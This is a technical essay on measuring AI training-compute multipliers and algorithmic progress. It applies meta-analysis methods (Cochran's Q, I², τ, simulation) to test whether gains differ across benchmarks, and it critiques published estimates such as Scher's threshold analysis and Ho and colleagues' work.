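### Chaining training-compute multipliers

When a gain exceeds one benchmark's range, an analyst can multiply training-compute multipliers from different benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark gives method B a multiplier of 6 over method A, with a 95% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 each way. A hard benchmark gives method C a multiplier of 5 over B, with a 95% interval that extends a factor of 1.6 each way. The multiplier of C over A is then 6 × 5 = 30. If the errors are independent, their margins in log10 units combine to √(0.18² + 0.20²) = 0.27, so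 the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 56.

This interval is valid only if B's multiplier over A is the same at high scores as at low ones. If the curves of A and B have different slopes, as in the earlier example with slope parameters of 2 and 3, a link measured at a score of 40% would be too small by a factor of 2.8 at 85%. Random errors partly cancel along a chain, but errors from slope differences can all be in the same direction, so a chain should have as few links as possible.

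Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the ratio between two references is constant across scores. They rejected a common ability scale because its units are not compute and new data would change every model's score.

| | One capability scale | Chained references |
|---|---|---|
| Link between weak and strong models | Models with scores on both easy and hard benchmarks | Models that two references can both measure |
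| Main assumption | One number describes each model on every benchmark | The ratio between two references is the same at every score |
| Unit | Points, which need a slope to become compute | Compute |
| Effect of new data | Can change the values of old models | Old values stay fixed if the references and links do |
| Gains that differ between skills | The average depends on the mix of benchmarks | Each skill can have its own chain, if it has enough bridging models |

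For training compute, the choice between a chain and a capability scale usually depends on the available data. A chain needs a model ladder for each reference method, and developers rarely publish one. A capability scale needs only scores, but the analyst must still find ladders to estimate its slope. The analyst can check either approach on two methods that one benchmark covers. If the direct multiplier is 4 and the one from the chain or scale is 12, both with narrow intervals, the chain or scale is wrong and the analyst shouldn't rely on it for models further apart.

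## Testing whether multipliers differ by more than noise

Multipliers estimated separately from each benchmark almost always differ, and part of the difference is error. Medical researchers have the same problem when trials of one drug give different results. They use meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods, to combine the trials and estimate how much the drug's effect really varies. The same methods work for compute multipliers, with benchmarks in place of trials and log10 multipliers in place of drug effects.

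### How much spread noise adds

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, then on average

variance of the observed log multipliers = τ² + average of the squared standard errors.

Here τ² is the variance of the true log multipliers, and τ is their true dispersion in decades. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) gives the same decomposition for medical studies. Suppose ten log multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.40 decades and each has a standard error of 0.25. The estimate of τ is then √(0.40² − 0.25²) = 0.31 decades. If the observed variance is smaller than the average error variance, the estimate is zero.

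The range from the lowest multiplier to the highest exaggerates dispersion more than the standard deviation does, and it grows with the number of benchmarks. Ten values drawn from one normal distribution have an expected range of 3.08 standard deviations. If ten benchmarks share one true multiplier and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25 decades, the expected range is 0.77 decades, so noise alone would typically make the highest estimate about six times the lowest. With twenty benchmarks the factor is 8.6, and with forty it is 12.

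### Six benchmarks

The next table shows invented results for one new method on six benchmarks. The estimated multipliers run from 1 to 20.

| Benchmark | Log10 multiplier (standard error) | Multiplier (95% interval) | Share of total weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 (0.10) | 2.5 (1.6 to 3.9) | 34% | 1.71 |
| B | 0.60 (0.10) | 4.0 (2.5 to 6.3) | 34% | 0.48 |
| C | 0.70 (0.15) | 5.0 (2.5 to 9.9) | 15% | 1.27 |
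| D | 0.50 (0.15) | 3.2 (1.6 to 6.2) | 15% | 0.04 |
| E | 1.30 (0.60) | 20 (1.3 to 300) | 1% | 1.64 |
| F | 0.00 (0.50) | 1.0 (0.1 to 9.5) | 1% | 1.13 |

1. Give each benchmark a weight w = 1/SE². Benchmark A has a weight of 100 and benchmark E a weight of 2.8. The weights sum to 295.7.
2. Calculate the precision-weighted mean, the sum of w × y divided by the sum of w, where y is the log multiplier. It is 0.531, a multiplier of 3.4.
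3. Calculate Cochran's Q, the sum of w × (y − mean)². Each term is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard errors. Here Q is 6.3.
4. Compare Q with its degrees of freedom, the number of benchmarks minus one. If all the true multipliers are equal, Q averages 5 for six benchmarks and follows a chi-squared distribution. A value of 6.3 or more would occur by chance 28% of the time.
5. Calculate I² = (Q − degrees of freedom)/Q, or zero if this is negative. It estimates the share of the observed variation that comes from true differences. Here it is (6.3 − 5)/6.3, or about 20%.

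The twentyfold range therefore provides little evidence that the multipliers differ. It comes entirely from benchmarks E and F, whose errors are so large that both estimates are within 1.3 standard errors of the mean. Removing both leaves the weighted mean at 3.4.

Q also gives an estimate of the true dispersion. The method of DerSimonian and Laird, the default in much software, uses

τ² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / (sum of w − sum of w²/sum of w) = 1.27/214.6 = 0.0059,

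so τ is 0.077 decades. Subtracting the average error variance from the ordinary variance, as in the decomposition above, gives 0.182 − 0.1125 = 0.069, and τ is 0.26 decades. The second estimate is more than three times the first because it gives E and F as much influence as A and B. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, reviewed sixteen estimators and recommended one by Paule and Mandel, which adjusts τ² until Q, recalculated with weights of 1/(SE² + τ²), equals its degrees of freedom. On the six benchmarks it gives 0.083 decades.

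A fixed-effect analysis assumes one true multiplier. A random-effects analysis treats the true log multipliers as draws from a distribution with standard deviation τ, and weights each benchmark by 1/(SE² + τ²). With the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ, the random-effects mean is again 3.4, but its 95% interval is 2.5 to 4.7, compared with 2.6 to 4.4 in the fixed-effect analysis.

That interval is for the average. Someone who wants to know what the method will do on another benchmark of the same kind needs a prediction interval, which also includes the true dispersion:

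mean ± t × √(τ² + SE of the mean²).

With t = 2.78, for four degrees of freedom, it runs from 1.8 to 6.7.

### What I² measures

I² measures the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences, which is easy to mistake for the size of those differences. Suppose τ is 0.05 decades, so most true multipliers are within about 12% of the centre. If the standard errors are 0.10 decades, true differences make up 20% of the variance. If very large tests reduce the errors to 0.01, the share rises to 96%, although the multipliers differ no more than before. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated larger and larger versions of a set of medical trials and found that the estimated τ² stayed the same on average while I² rose to nearly 100%.

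Julian Higgins, who helped introduce I² in 2002, co-wrote a paper the next year that tentatively labelled values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) object that researchers now apply these labels far beyond the clinical trials they were meant for. They recommend reporting τ to describe how much effects differ. For multipliers, 10^τ is the factor by which a true multiplier typically differs from the centre. This factor is 1.2 in the six-benchmark example.

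I² is also unreliable when there are few benchmarks. Von Hippel calculated that I² averages 12% with seven studies and no true differences, because negative values are set to zero. The 20% in the example is not much higher. When true differences cause 80% of the variance, I² tends to be too low. Von Hippel puts its average for seven studies at 52%, although his formula for the distribution of Q implies about 71%.

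### Why a null result does not show equal gains

A test with few benchmarks can easily miss real dispersion. von Hippel notes that Q follows a chi-squared distribution scaled by 1 + τ²/SE² if all standard errors are equal and the true log multipliers are normally distributed. The table uses this result to show how often the test would detect a given dispersion, with standard errors of 0.25 decades and the usual 5% significance level.

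| Number of benchmarks | τ = 0.125 (typical factor 1.3) | τ = 0.25 (typical factor 1.8) | τ = 0.5 (typical factor 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 35% | 82% |
| 10 | 14% | 49% | 95% |
| 20 | 19% | 72% | over 99% |
| 40 | 28% | 92% | over 99% |

With ten benchmarks, the test misses a typical 1.8-fold difference about half the time. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* notes that some researchers use a 10% significance level to compensate, but still calls the test "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies. Adding benchmarks or estimating each multiplier more precisely makes the test more likely to detect a difference. If the standard errors were 0.125 instead of 0.25, a τ of 0.25 would be twice the standard error, and the test would detect it 82% of the time with six benchmarks.

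A confidence interval for τ shows how much the multipliers could still differ when the test finds no significant difference. The Q-profile method, one of the two that Veroniki and colleagues recommend, recalculates Q with weights of 1/(SE² + τ²) for every possible τ and keeps the values of τ for which Q lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution. For the six benchmarks, the interval runs from 0 to 0.90 decades, so the data are compatible with identical multipliers and with multipliers that typically differ from the centre by a factor of 8.

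E and F cause much of this uncertainty. Without them, the upper limit is 0.46 decades, or a factor of 2.9. An analyst can leave out imprecise benchmarks if the rule for excluding them depends only on precision and is fixed before anyone looks at the multipliers. To claim that a method helps all skills about equally, the analyst needs an upper limit for τ that is small enough to ignore, which six benchmarks will rarely give.

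### Scores near the floor

All these calculations assume that the error in each log multiplier is normal and has a known size. Neither assumption holds near the floor. On the free-answer example curve, a model that solves k questions gets a standard error of about 1/(2√k) decades. Its inverse-variance weight is therefore about 4k, so a lucky score gets more weight than an unlucky one.

Suppose a new model is expected to solve four questions on each of two tests, but solves two on the first and eight on the second. The first log multiplier is 0.35 decades too low and the second is 0.35 decades too high, so their plain average is correct. The weighted mean gives the second test four times the weight of the first, so it is 0.21 decades too high, which inflates the multiplier by a factor of 1.6. Q will be wrong too, because it uses the same weights. A model that solves nothing has no log multiplier,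 and a multiplier with an open-ended confidence interval has no meaningful standard error.

A joint likelihood avoids these problems by working with the numbers of correct answers directly. For each benchmark b, it assumes that

correct answers ~ Binomial(n_b, s_b), with

s_b = floor_b + (ceiling_b − floor_b) × logistic(a_b × (x + θ_b − m_b)).

Here n_b is the number of questions, s_b is the expected score, and x is the new model's log compute. The slope parameter a_b and midpoint m_b describe the benchmark's reference curve. The log multiplier θ_b comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The same formula applies to the old method's ladder models, with θ_b = 0. The software fits the curves, μ and τ together. A score of zero needs no adjustment, and a score at chance has little influence because many values of θ_b fit it almost equally well. Extra noise, such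 as variation between training runs, needs its own term.

Medical statisticians use similar models when the outcome is a rare event. In *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2018) compared the conventional method with six models that use the counts directly. They concluded that such models can give better results but may be difficult for the software to fit. In the simulations in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, a standard method worked well when each study had at least 250 participants. When studies were small and events rare, an exact likelihood gave much less biased estimates of τ², though the estimates of the average effect remained biased.

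*Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* reports that the conventional method, with a small correction for zeros, did better than the count models when there were few studies. An analyst with six benchmarks should therefore calculate τ both ways. If the results disagree, the simulation described below can show which method is less biased for tests of that size.

Benchmarks on which every model scores near the floor can make multipliers seem to agree. A similar problem arose in a medical review, *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, which combined ten groups of children who had had an inflammatory illness linked to COVID-19. Seven of the groups had no cases of lasting heart weakness, and I² was 0%. The reviewers did not take this as evidence that the groups were alike, because there were too few cases to tell.

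### Errors that all the benchmarks share

Some errors affect every benchmark in the same way. If the new model used twice as much compute as the analyst assumed, every multiplier is twice what it should be. On the log scale, all six values and their mean are 0.30 too high, but the differences between the values are unaffected, and so are Q and τ. A lucky training run that improves the model equally on every benchmark has the same effect.

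The standard errors in Q should therefore leave out shared errors. Suppose the new model's compute is known to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence, which is a standard error of 0.24 decades. If an analyst adds this to the error of each of the six benchmarks, Q falls from 6.3 to 3.0 and I² from 20% to zero. Real dispersion could disappear in the same way. The correct method is to calculate Q and τ without the compute error, then add it once to the error of the mean:

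√(0.070² + 0.24²) = 0.25 decades.

The interval for the average multiplier of 3.4 now runs from 1.1 to 11. The compute error is by far the larger source of this uncertainty, and adding benchmarks would not reduce it. We can know that a method's multiplier is three times as large for mathematics as for history without knowing whether the two multipliers are 3 and 1 or 9 and 3.

Some shared errors don't cancel. If the analyst overestimates how far apart the ladder models are in compute, all the reference curves stretch along the compute axis. A 20% stretch could turn shifts of 0.5 and 1.0 decades into 0.6 and 1.2, increasing the difference between them by 20% too. An error in a slope shared by several multipliers has the same effect, because each log multiplier is a gain divided by that slope. Both errors can exaggerate or shrink real dispersion, but they can't create it where the true shifts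 are equal.

Training noise is partly shared across benchmarks. One run may produce a model that is better at everything, while another may produce one that is better at programming but worse at history. Only the shared part cancels when multipliers are compared, so each benchmark's standard error should include the part that differs between benchmarks. Leaving it out makes Q too large.

### Simulating benchmarks with the same multiplier

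The formulas for Q and τ account only for errors included in the standard errors, so they leave out biases from the curve fit, the choice of usable scores or the treatment of values near the floor or ceiling. A simulation can include these biases by repeating the whole analysis on artificial data in which every benchmark has the same true shift.

1. Fit the reference curves and calculate the average shift from the real data.
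2. Use that shift for every benchmark to calculate the new model's expected scores.
3. Draw new scores for the new model and for every ladder model. Include item noise, with related questions kept in groups, and the training noise that differs between benchmarks. Draw each shared error once per round and apply it to all benchmarks.
4. Refit the curves, apply the same rules for excluding scores, and recalculate all the multipliers.
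5. Record Q and the standard deviation of the log multipliers.
6. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of rounds with a spread at least as large as the observed one is the probability of getting such a spread from noise alone.

The measure of spread has to be chosen in advance, because different measures can give different answers. If the six benchmarks shared one true multiplier and had normal errors of the stated sizes, the expected range would be about sevenfold. A range of twentyfold or more would occur about 13% of the time, and a Q of 6.3 or more would occur 28% of the time. The range is the worse measure because it depends almost entirely on the two noisiest benchmarks.

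Ho and colleagues used the same kind of check to test whether AI capabilities had begun to grow faster. They fit two straight lines to the capability scores and counted the change as an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. On artificial data with no acceleration, this method gave false positives in 38% of cases on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data). In the real data, the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. Without the simulation, a reader could easily have taken a result so close to the threshold as strong evidence of acceleration.

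The simulation should also be run with true dispersion added, for example with τ set to 0.2 decades. If the analysis rarely detects this dispersion, a null result on the real data is only weak evidence that the multipliers don't differ.

If the simulation leaves out a source of error, the simulated spread will be too small and the real spread will look significant. The earlier check, which treats one old-method model as new, can reveal this. If that model's multipliers on the different benchmarks give a Q far above the degrees of freedom, the standard errors are too small or the curves have the wrong shape.

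### What real dispersion looks like

When the true multipliers differ, the precise estimates differ by more than their errors can explain. Here is a second invented set, with estimates ranging only from 2 to 10.

| Type of benchmark | Log10 multipliers (standard errors) | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.30 (0.10), 0.35 (0.10), 0.40 (0.15) | 2.2 times |
| Mathematics | 0.90 (0.10), 1.00 (0.10), 0.95 (0.15) | 8.9 times |

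The highest estimate is five times the lowest, compared with twenty times in the first example. But noise alone would almost never produce a Q of 46.5 on 5 degrees of freedom. I² is 89% and τ is 0.32 decades. Q is below 1 within both the mathematics group and the factual knowledge group, so nearly all the variation is between the two groups. The mathematics multiplier is 4.1 times the factual knowledge multiplier, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 6.1.

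The grouping has to come from a reason stated beforehand, such as extra mathematical text in the training data, because six benchmarks can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and one of those splits will often show a difference by chance. Different slopes for the two methods could also produce a difference between the groups if all the mathematics scores were near the ceiling and all the knowledge scores near the middle, even if the gains at equal positions on the curves were identical.

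If each benchmark is large enough, the analyst can confirm a difference on separate questions by splitting each benchmark at random into two halves. Every multiplier is then estimated twice, with separate reference curves for each half. True differences appear in both halves but luck with particular questions does not, so the covariance between the two sets of log multipliers estimates τ² without item noise. Training noise and errors in the shape of the curves can still affect both halves, so a second model trained with the new method would be a stronger test. If mathematics again had about four times the multiplier of factual knowledge, the difference would be unlikely to come from chance in a single training run.

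## What remains of the published spreads after these checks

Epoch AI's 2026 survey collects estimates of how fast training methods improve, with error bars that run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Explaining so wide a range requires knowing what differs between the estimates, which can be the benchmark, the score threshold, the family of models or the statistical method. Only a comparison between benchmarks can show whether a training method helps one skill more than another.

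In the survey, the studies differ in data, period and method all at once. Their central estimates are much closer together than the error bars, between 3× and 20× a year. Five of them come with an interval:

- 3× (1.5 to 64) from tests of text prediction
- 3× (2 to 40) from METR's time horizons
- 6× (2 to 50) from the Rosetta Stone capability scores, using the slopes of model families
- 20× (7 to 40) from the same scores, using a regression on compute and release date
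- 20× (2 to 200, an 80% interval) from an analysis by Aaron Scher

Converting each interval to a standard error on the log scale gives a Cochran's Q of 7.0 on 4 degrees of freedom, a value that would be exceeded by chance 14% of the time. Without the regression, Q is 1.3 on 3 degrees of freedom. The test is rough because the intervals are asymmetric and the studies share many models. Still, the stated errors are large enough to account for all the disagreement between the studies.

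The choice of method could also produce the sevenfold spread between the studies in the survey. On nearly the same capability scores, Ho and colleagues' central estimates differ by as much, from 2.7× a year (1.1 to 6.5) with one slope fitted through all models to 20× with the regression. The rate also depends on the choice of models. With the family slopes, it is 6× a year among the most capable models at each date and 9× among those with the best training methods at each date.

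### Score thresholds on one index

Scher's December 2025 analysis keeps the method fixed and varies the score threshold. It uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each threshold on the index, Scher found the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models' log compute against release date gives the yearly rate.

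| Threshold | Years covered | Models on the line | Yearly rate | 95% factor from compute errors | Yearly rate with any one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 7 | 16 | 1.7 | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3 | 70 | 4.1 | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 2.3 | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 8 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 7.8 to 33 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 7 | 210 | 3.6 | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 14 to 26 |
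| 35 | 0.6 | 5 | 26 | 9 | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 6 | 17 | 8 | 8.5 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 0.6 | 6 | 30,000 | 10 | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.1 | 7 million | – |
| 55 | 0.13 | 2 | 11 | 140,000 | – |
| 60 | 0.15 | 2 | 5.7 | 30,000 | – |

The rates and the leave-one-out results are Scher's. The factors for compute errors assume that each compute estimate has an independent 95% error of a factor of 3, and that the models on a line are evenly spaced in time. For n models over T years, with a standard error of σ decades in each compute estimate, the standard error of the slope is

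σ / (T × √(n(n + 1)/(12(n − 1)))) decades a year.

A 95% error of a factor of 3 corresponds to a σ of log10(3)/1.96, or 0.243 decades. At the threshold of 20, with eight models over 2.3 years, the standard error is 0.11 decades a year, so the 95% margin of error is a factor of 1.7. At the threshold of 50, with two models released 36 days apart, the margin is a factor of 7 million.

The rates run from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year, a 14,000-fold range, and both extremes come from short periods. The two models at the threshold of 50 differ in compute by only about 8%, and the 2.1× rate assumes that compute would keep falling at that pace for a whole year. The line for the threshold of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The drop was that large because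 Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week.

Only five thresholds have about a year or more of data. Their rates run from 8.6× to 210×, a 24-fold range, down from 14,000-fold. The three thresholds with more than two years of data (5, 15 and 20) give rates between 8.6× and 16×, a 1.8-fold range.

Whether the 24-fold range exceeds the noise depends on the accuracy of the compute estimates. If they are accurate to within a factor of 3, Q for the five thresholds is 27 on 4 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would produce. If they are accurate only to within a factor of 10, as some of Epoch AI's estimates are, Q falls to 6.1, and chance alone would produce a larger value 19% of the time. The three longest lines agree within their errors even if the estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, with a Q of 2.7 on 2 degrees of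 freedom.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the lines share models. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, so an error in its compute estimate affects all four lines. Weaker early models are missing because they lack either a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate. The line for 5 therefore starts with a model that scores far above 5 and used more compute than a score of 5 requires, which makes the rate too high.

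The rate at the threshold of 25 is harder to explain away, because it stays at 50× or more whichever model is left out. The line starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and one of the later models on it, EXAONE 4.0, has only 1.2 billion parameters. The rate may reflect a real gain for small models, but it could also come from training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, or from the unusually large amount of compute Meta used.

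### How Scher averages the rates, and an objection

Scher summarises the table in two ways. The median of the twelve rates is 16× a year. The weighted mean of the slopes, which gives more weight to thresholds with better data and none to thresholds of 50 and above, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57× (about 60×).

Most of the gap between the weighted mean and the median comes from one threshold, 45. Its line has a slope of 4.48 orders of magnitude a year and gets 8 of the 68 units of weight. Leaving it out lowers the weighted mean from 57× to 25× but would hardly change the median, so the median is the safer summary of rates with such large errors.

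The median is less stable when the choice of compute estimates changes:

| Compute estimates included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most reliable | 13 | 47 |
| The most reliable and the next category (main analysis) | 16 | 57 |
| All | 70 | 55 |

The last row adds xAI's Grok 4, and the rates for thresholds of 50 and above rise to between 100 million and 3 × 10¹⁶ a year. These thresholds count towards the median but have no weight in the mean.

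One critic took the spread as proof that the method is unreliable. The method includes only models that used less compute than their predecessors, so its estimates must show progress, but the amount ranges from almost none to a factor of many thousands and depends on choices that should hardly matter. The critic also suspected that the average depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training.

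On the first point, Scher replied that most of the rates, however uncertain each one is, exceed the 3× a year that earlier work on pre-training had suggested. On the second, Scher recalculated the figures without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the result did not depend on these two models, but still considered the fall in the mean large for such a small change in the data.

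This is a reasonable defence of the claim that progress is faster than 3× a year, but not of the individual rates. At the threshold of 10, leaving out one of the three models can change the rate from 70× to 1.2× or to 10 million×. The leave-one-out check also can't detect a bias that affects all the lines.

Selecting the model with the lowest estimated compute at each date creates such a bias, because it favours models whose compute the analyst has underestimated. Suppose many equally good models all used the same compute, and 95% of the estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the true value. The lowest of five estimates is then too low by a factor of 1.9 on average, and the lowest of fifty by a factor of 3.5. If the number of models grew from five to fifty over two years, the analyst would find progress of 1.4× a year where there was none. If the 95% range were a factor of 10 instead, the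 false progress would be 1.9× a year.

Reasoning models also raise the rates, because they reach a given score with less training compute but use more compute to answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of at least 47× a year. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

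Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. For one threshold, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in compute over the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted a 13-fold one. They disagreed much more about the quality of the evidence than about the likely rate.

### Capability buckets

Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation with their capability scores. They grouped models into buckets 0.3 capability units wide and measured how fast compute fell within each bucket that had at least three models on the line. The ten buckets gave yearly rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They call this method quite unreliable and use it only as a rough check on their main result.

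| Capability bucket | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 400 |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 300 |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 10 |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 40 |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 20 |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 2 |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 2 |

The ten rates come from overlapping buckets, so they are not independent measurements. The two highest rates come from buckets that share two thirds of their range. Moving the bucket up from 1.2–1.5 to 1.4–1.7 lowers the rate from 400× to 10×.

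An analyst can still choose where non-overlapping buckets start. Buckets starting at 0.8, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.0 give rates of 5, 400, 40 and 2, a 200-fold range. Buckets starting at 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 give rates of 3, 10, 40 and 2, a 20-fold range. Moving two of the boundaries therefore changes the spread tenfold.

The width of the buckets adds another error. With the paper's central slope of 0.168 units per unit of ln compute, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of exp(0.3/0.168), or about 6, in compute. If the first model on a line is near the top of the bucket and the last is near the bottom, compute can fall sixfold without any improvement in methods. This would multiply the estimated annual rate by 6 if the line covers a year, and by 6⁴, or about 1,300, if it covers three months. The paper does not list how long each line covers, so readers can't remove the lines with short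 periods as they can in Scher's table.

Ho and colleagues also measured progress vertically, as the rise in capability among models with about the same training compute. Across 19 levels of compute, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With the same slope of 0.168, these rates convert to compute multipliers of between 1.8× and about 14,000× a year. That is far wider than the 200-fold range for compute, although the capability rates themselves differ only 16-fold. The median converts to 11×, close to the 10× from the buckets.

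### Accuracy thresholds in image recognition

Researchers noticed the effect of thresholds well before the current debate. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They calculated how long it took for the training compute needed to reach a given accuracy to halve. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from these halving times.

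| Accuracy threshold | Halving time (months) | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 246,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as about a tenfold difference, which is correct for the halving times. Expressed as yearly rates, the same results differ by a factor of 84,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the top threshold. Without it, the halving times differ by a factor of 1.4 and the yearly rates by a factor of 1.6.

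The choice of test images can't explain the jump, because ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 points at 88%. But the best models without extra training data reached about 87%, so very few models can have passed 88%, and probably only within a short period. The threshold may also be close to the older methods' ceiling, in which case better estimates wouldn't make the rates agree.

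The rate rises steadily as the threshold increases from 60% to 84%. Newer methods may really have gained more at high accuracy. Progress may also have sped up over time, since models reached the higher thresholds later. The table has no error bars, so the rise from 2.9× to 4.7× may not be significant.

Measurement choices matter even at a fixed threshold. In an earlier study, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known models and found a halving time of 16 months at the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model that gets about 63% right. That is 1.7× a year, compared with about 2.9× in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that retraining gave the old models the benefit of modern software, which would make the measured progress too small.

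Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred approach uses all accuracy levels at once and assumes a single rate. It gives a halving time of nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5× a year (1.4 to 10). This avoids choosing a threshold but hides any real difference in rate between thresholds.

### Text prediction, where there is no chance level

Floors and ceilings can't explain every wide interval. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used perplexity, which has no chance level or answer key. They fitted scaling formulas to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves about every eight months.

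The abstract of the March 2024 version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the abstract of the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The second interval is wider despite its lower confidence level, but it combines the results of many formulas, whereas the first comes from one preferred formula.

| Version | Formula | Halving time in months | Yearly rate |
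|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| March 2024 | Ten best combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| Conference | Preferred | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3, a 90% interval) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Conference | All combined | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

The 95% interval from the preferred formula spans a factor of 3.2 in the first version and would span about 4.3 in the second. The combined interval spans a factor of 12 in the first version and 13 in the second. Most of the width of the interval in the second abstract therefore comes from not knowing which formula is right. Epoch AI's survey uses the wider interval for its range of 1.5× to 64× a year. The survey and the text of the conference paper both call this wider interval a 95% interval, but the abstract calls it a 90% interval.

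Allowing for several formulas gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty better than relying on one, but all of them might share a wrong assumption. In the survey, Anson Ho, the first author of both versions, writes that their approach treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, or could be faster.

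The choice of data can matter as much as the formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried counting every token a model saw in training, including repeated text, instead of the size of the text collection. Many papers did not report how many passes the model made through its text. Assuming one pass for those models gave a halving time of 9.1 months, or 2.5× a year. Dropping about 90 such models instead gave 3.5 months, or 11× a year.

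They also compared models directly at three levels of performance, much as Scher did. The halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM (a rate of 1.8× a year), 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 (4.1×) and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher (3.3×). The spread is small compared with the thousandfold differences on benchmark thresholds, probably because the comparisons cover several years and perplexity doesn't level off at a maximum score.

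Even this small spread more likely comes from which models happened to be in each range of losses than from a real effect of the performance level. The range counted as Megatron-LM's level, 2.87 to 3.06, overlaps with the range for GPT-2, 2.79 to 2.93. The true rates at two such similar levels are unlikely to differ by a factor of 2.3.

### Estimates for separate benchmarks

Very few estimates compare the same method on several benchmarks.

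The text prediction study covers WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Its preferred formula assumes the same rate of progress on all three, while another allows a separate rate for each. In the March version, the two formulas predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost equally well, with squared errors of 0.0486 and 0.0485. In the conference version, the formula with separate rates did somewhat better, with an error of about 0.042 compared with 0.048. This is weak evidence that the rates differ, and because WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 have the same test text, the study effectively covers only two benchmarks.

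Published multipliers for the transformer vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) for text prediction, compared with a mixture of older architectures. They also cite Hernandez and Brown's multiplier of 61 for English-to-French translation, compared with one older design. The 61 is outside the interval for text prediction, but it has no interval of its own, and the two estimates use different baselines as well as different benchmarks. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the benchmark, especially as the transformer's multiplier also grows with scale.

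An older study, by Davidson and colleagues in 2023, looked at improvements made after pre-training. Epoch AI summarises its results as multipliers of usually 5 to 30 for individual techniques, based on rough calculations. This sixfold range is between techniques, so it doesn't measure how much one technique's multiplier varies between benchmarks.

For some estimates on a single benchmark, both the score and the size of the test are public, so readers can calculate the item noise themselves. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU gave 2× to 5× a year, or a multiplier between 32 and 3,125:

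1. OpenAI reports a score of 85.3% at the high reasoning setting. With 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.30 points.
2. On the example curve, the local slope at 85.3% is 23.6 points per decade, so the standard error of the shift is 0.013 decades.
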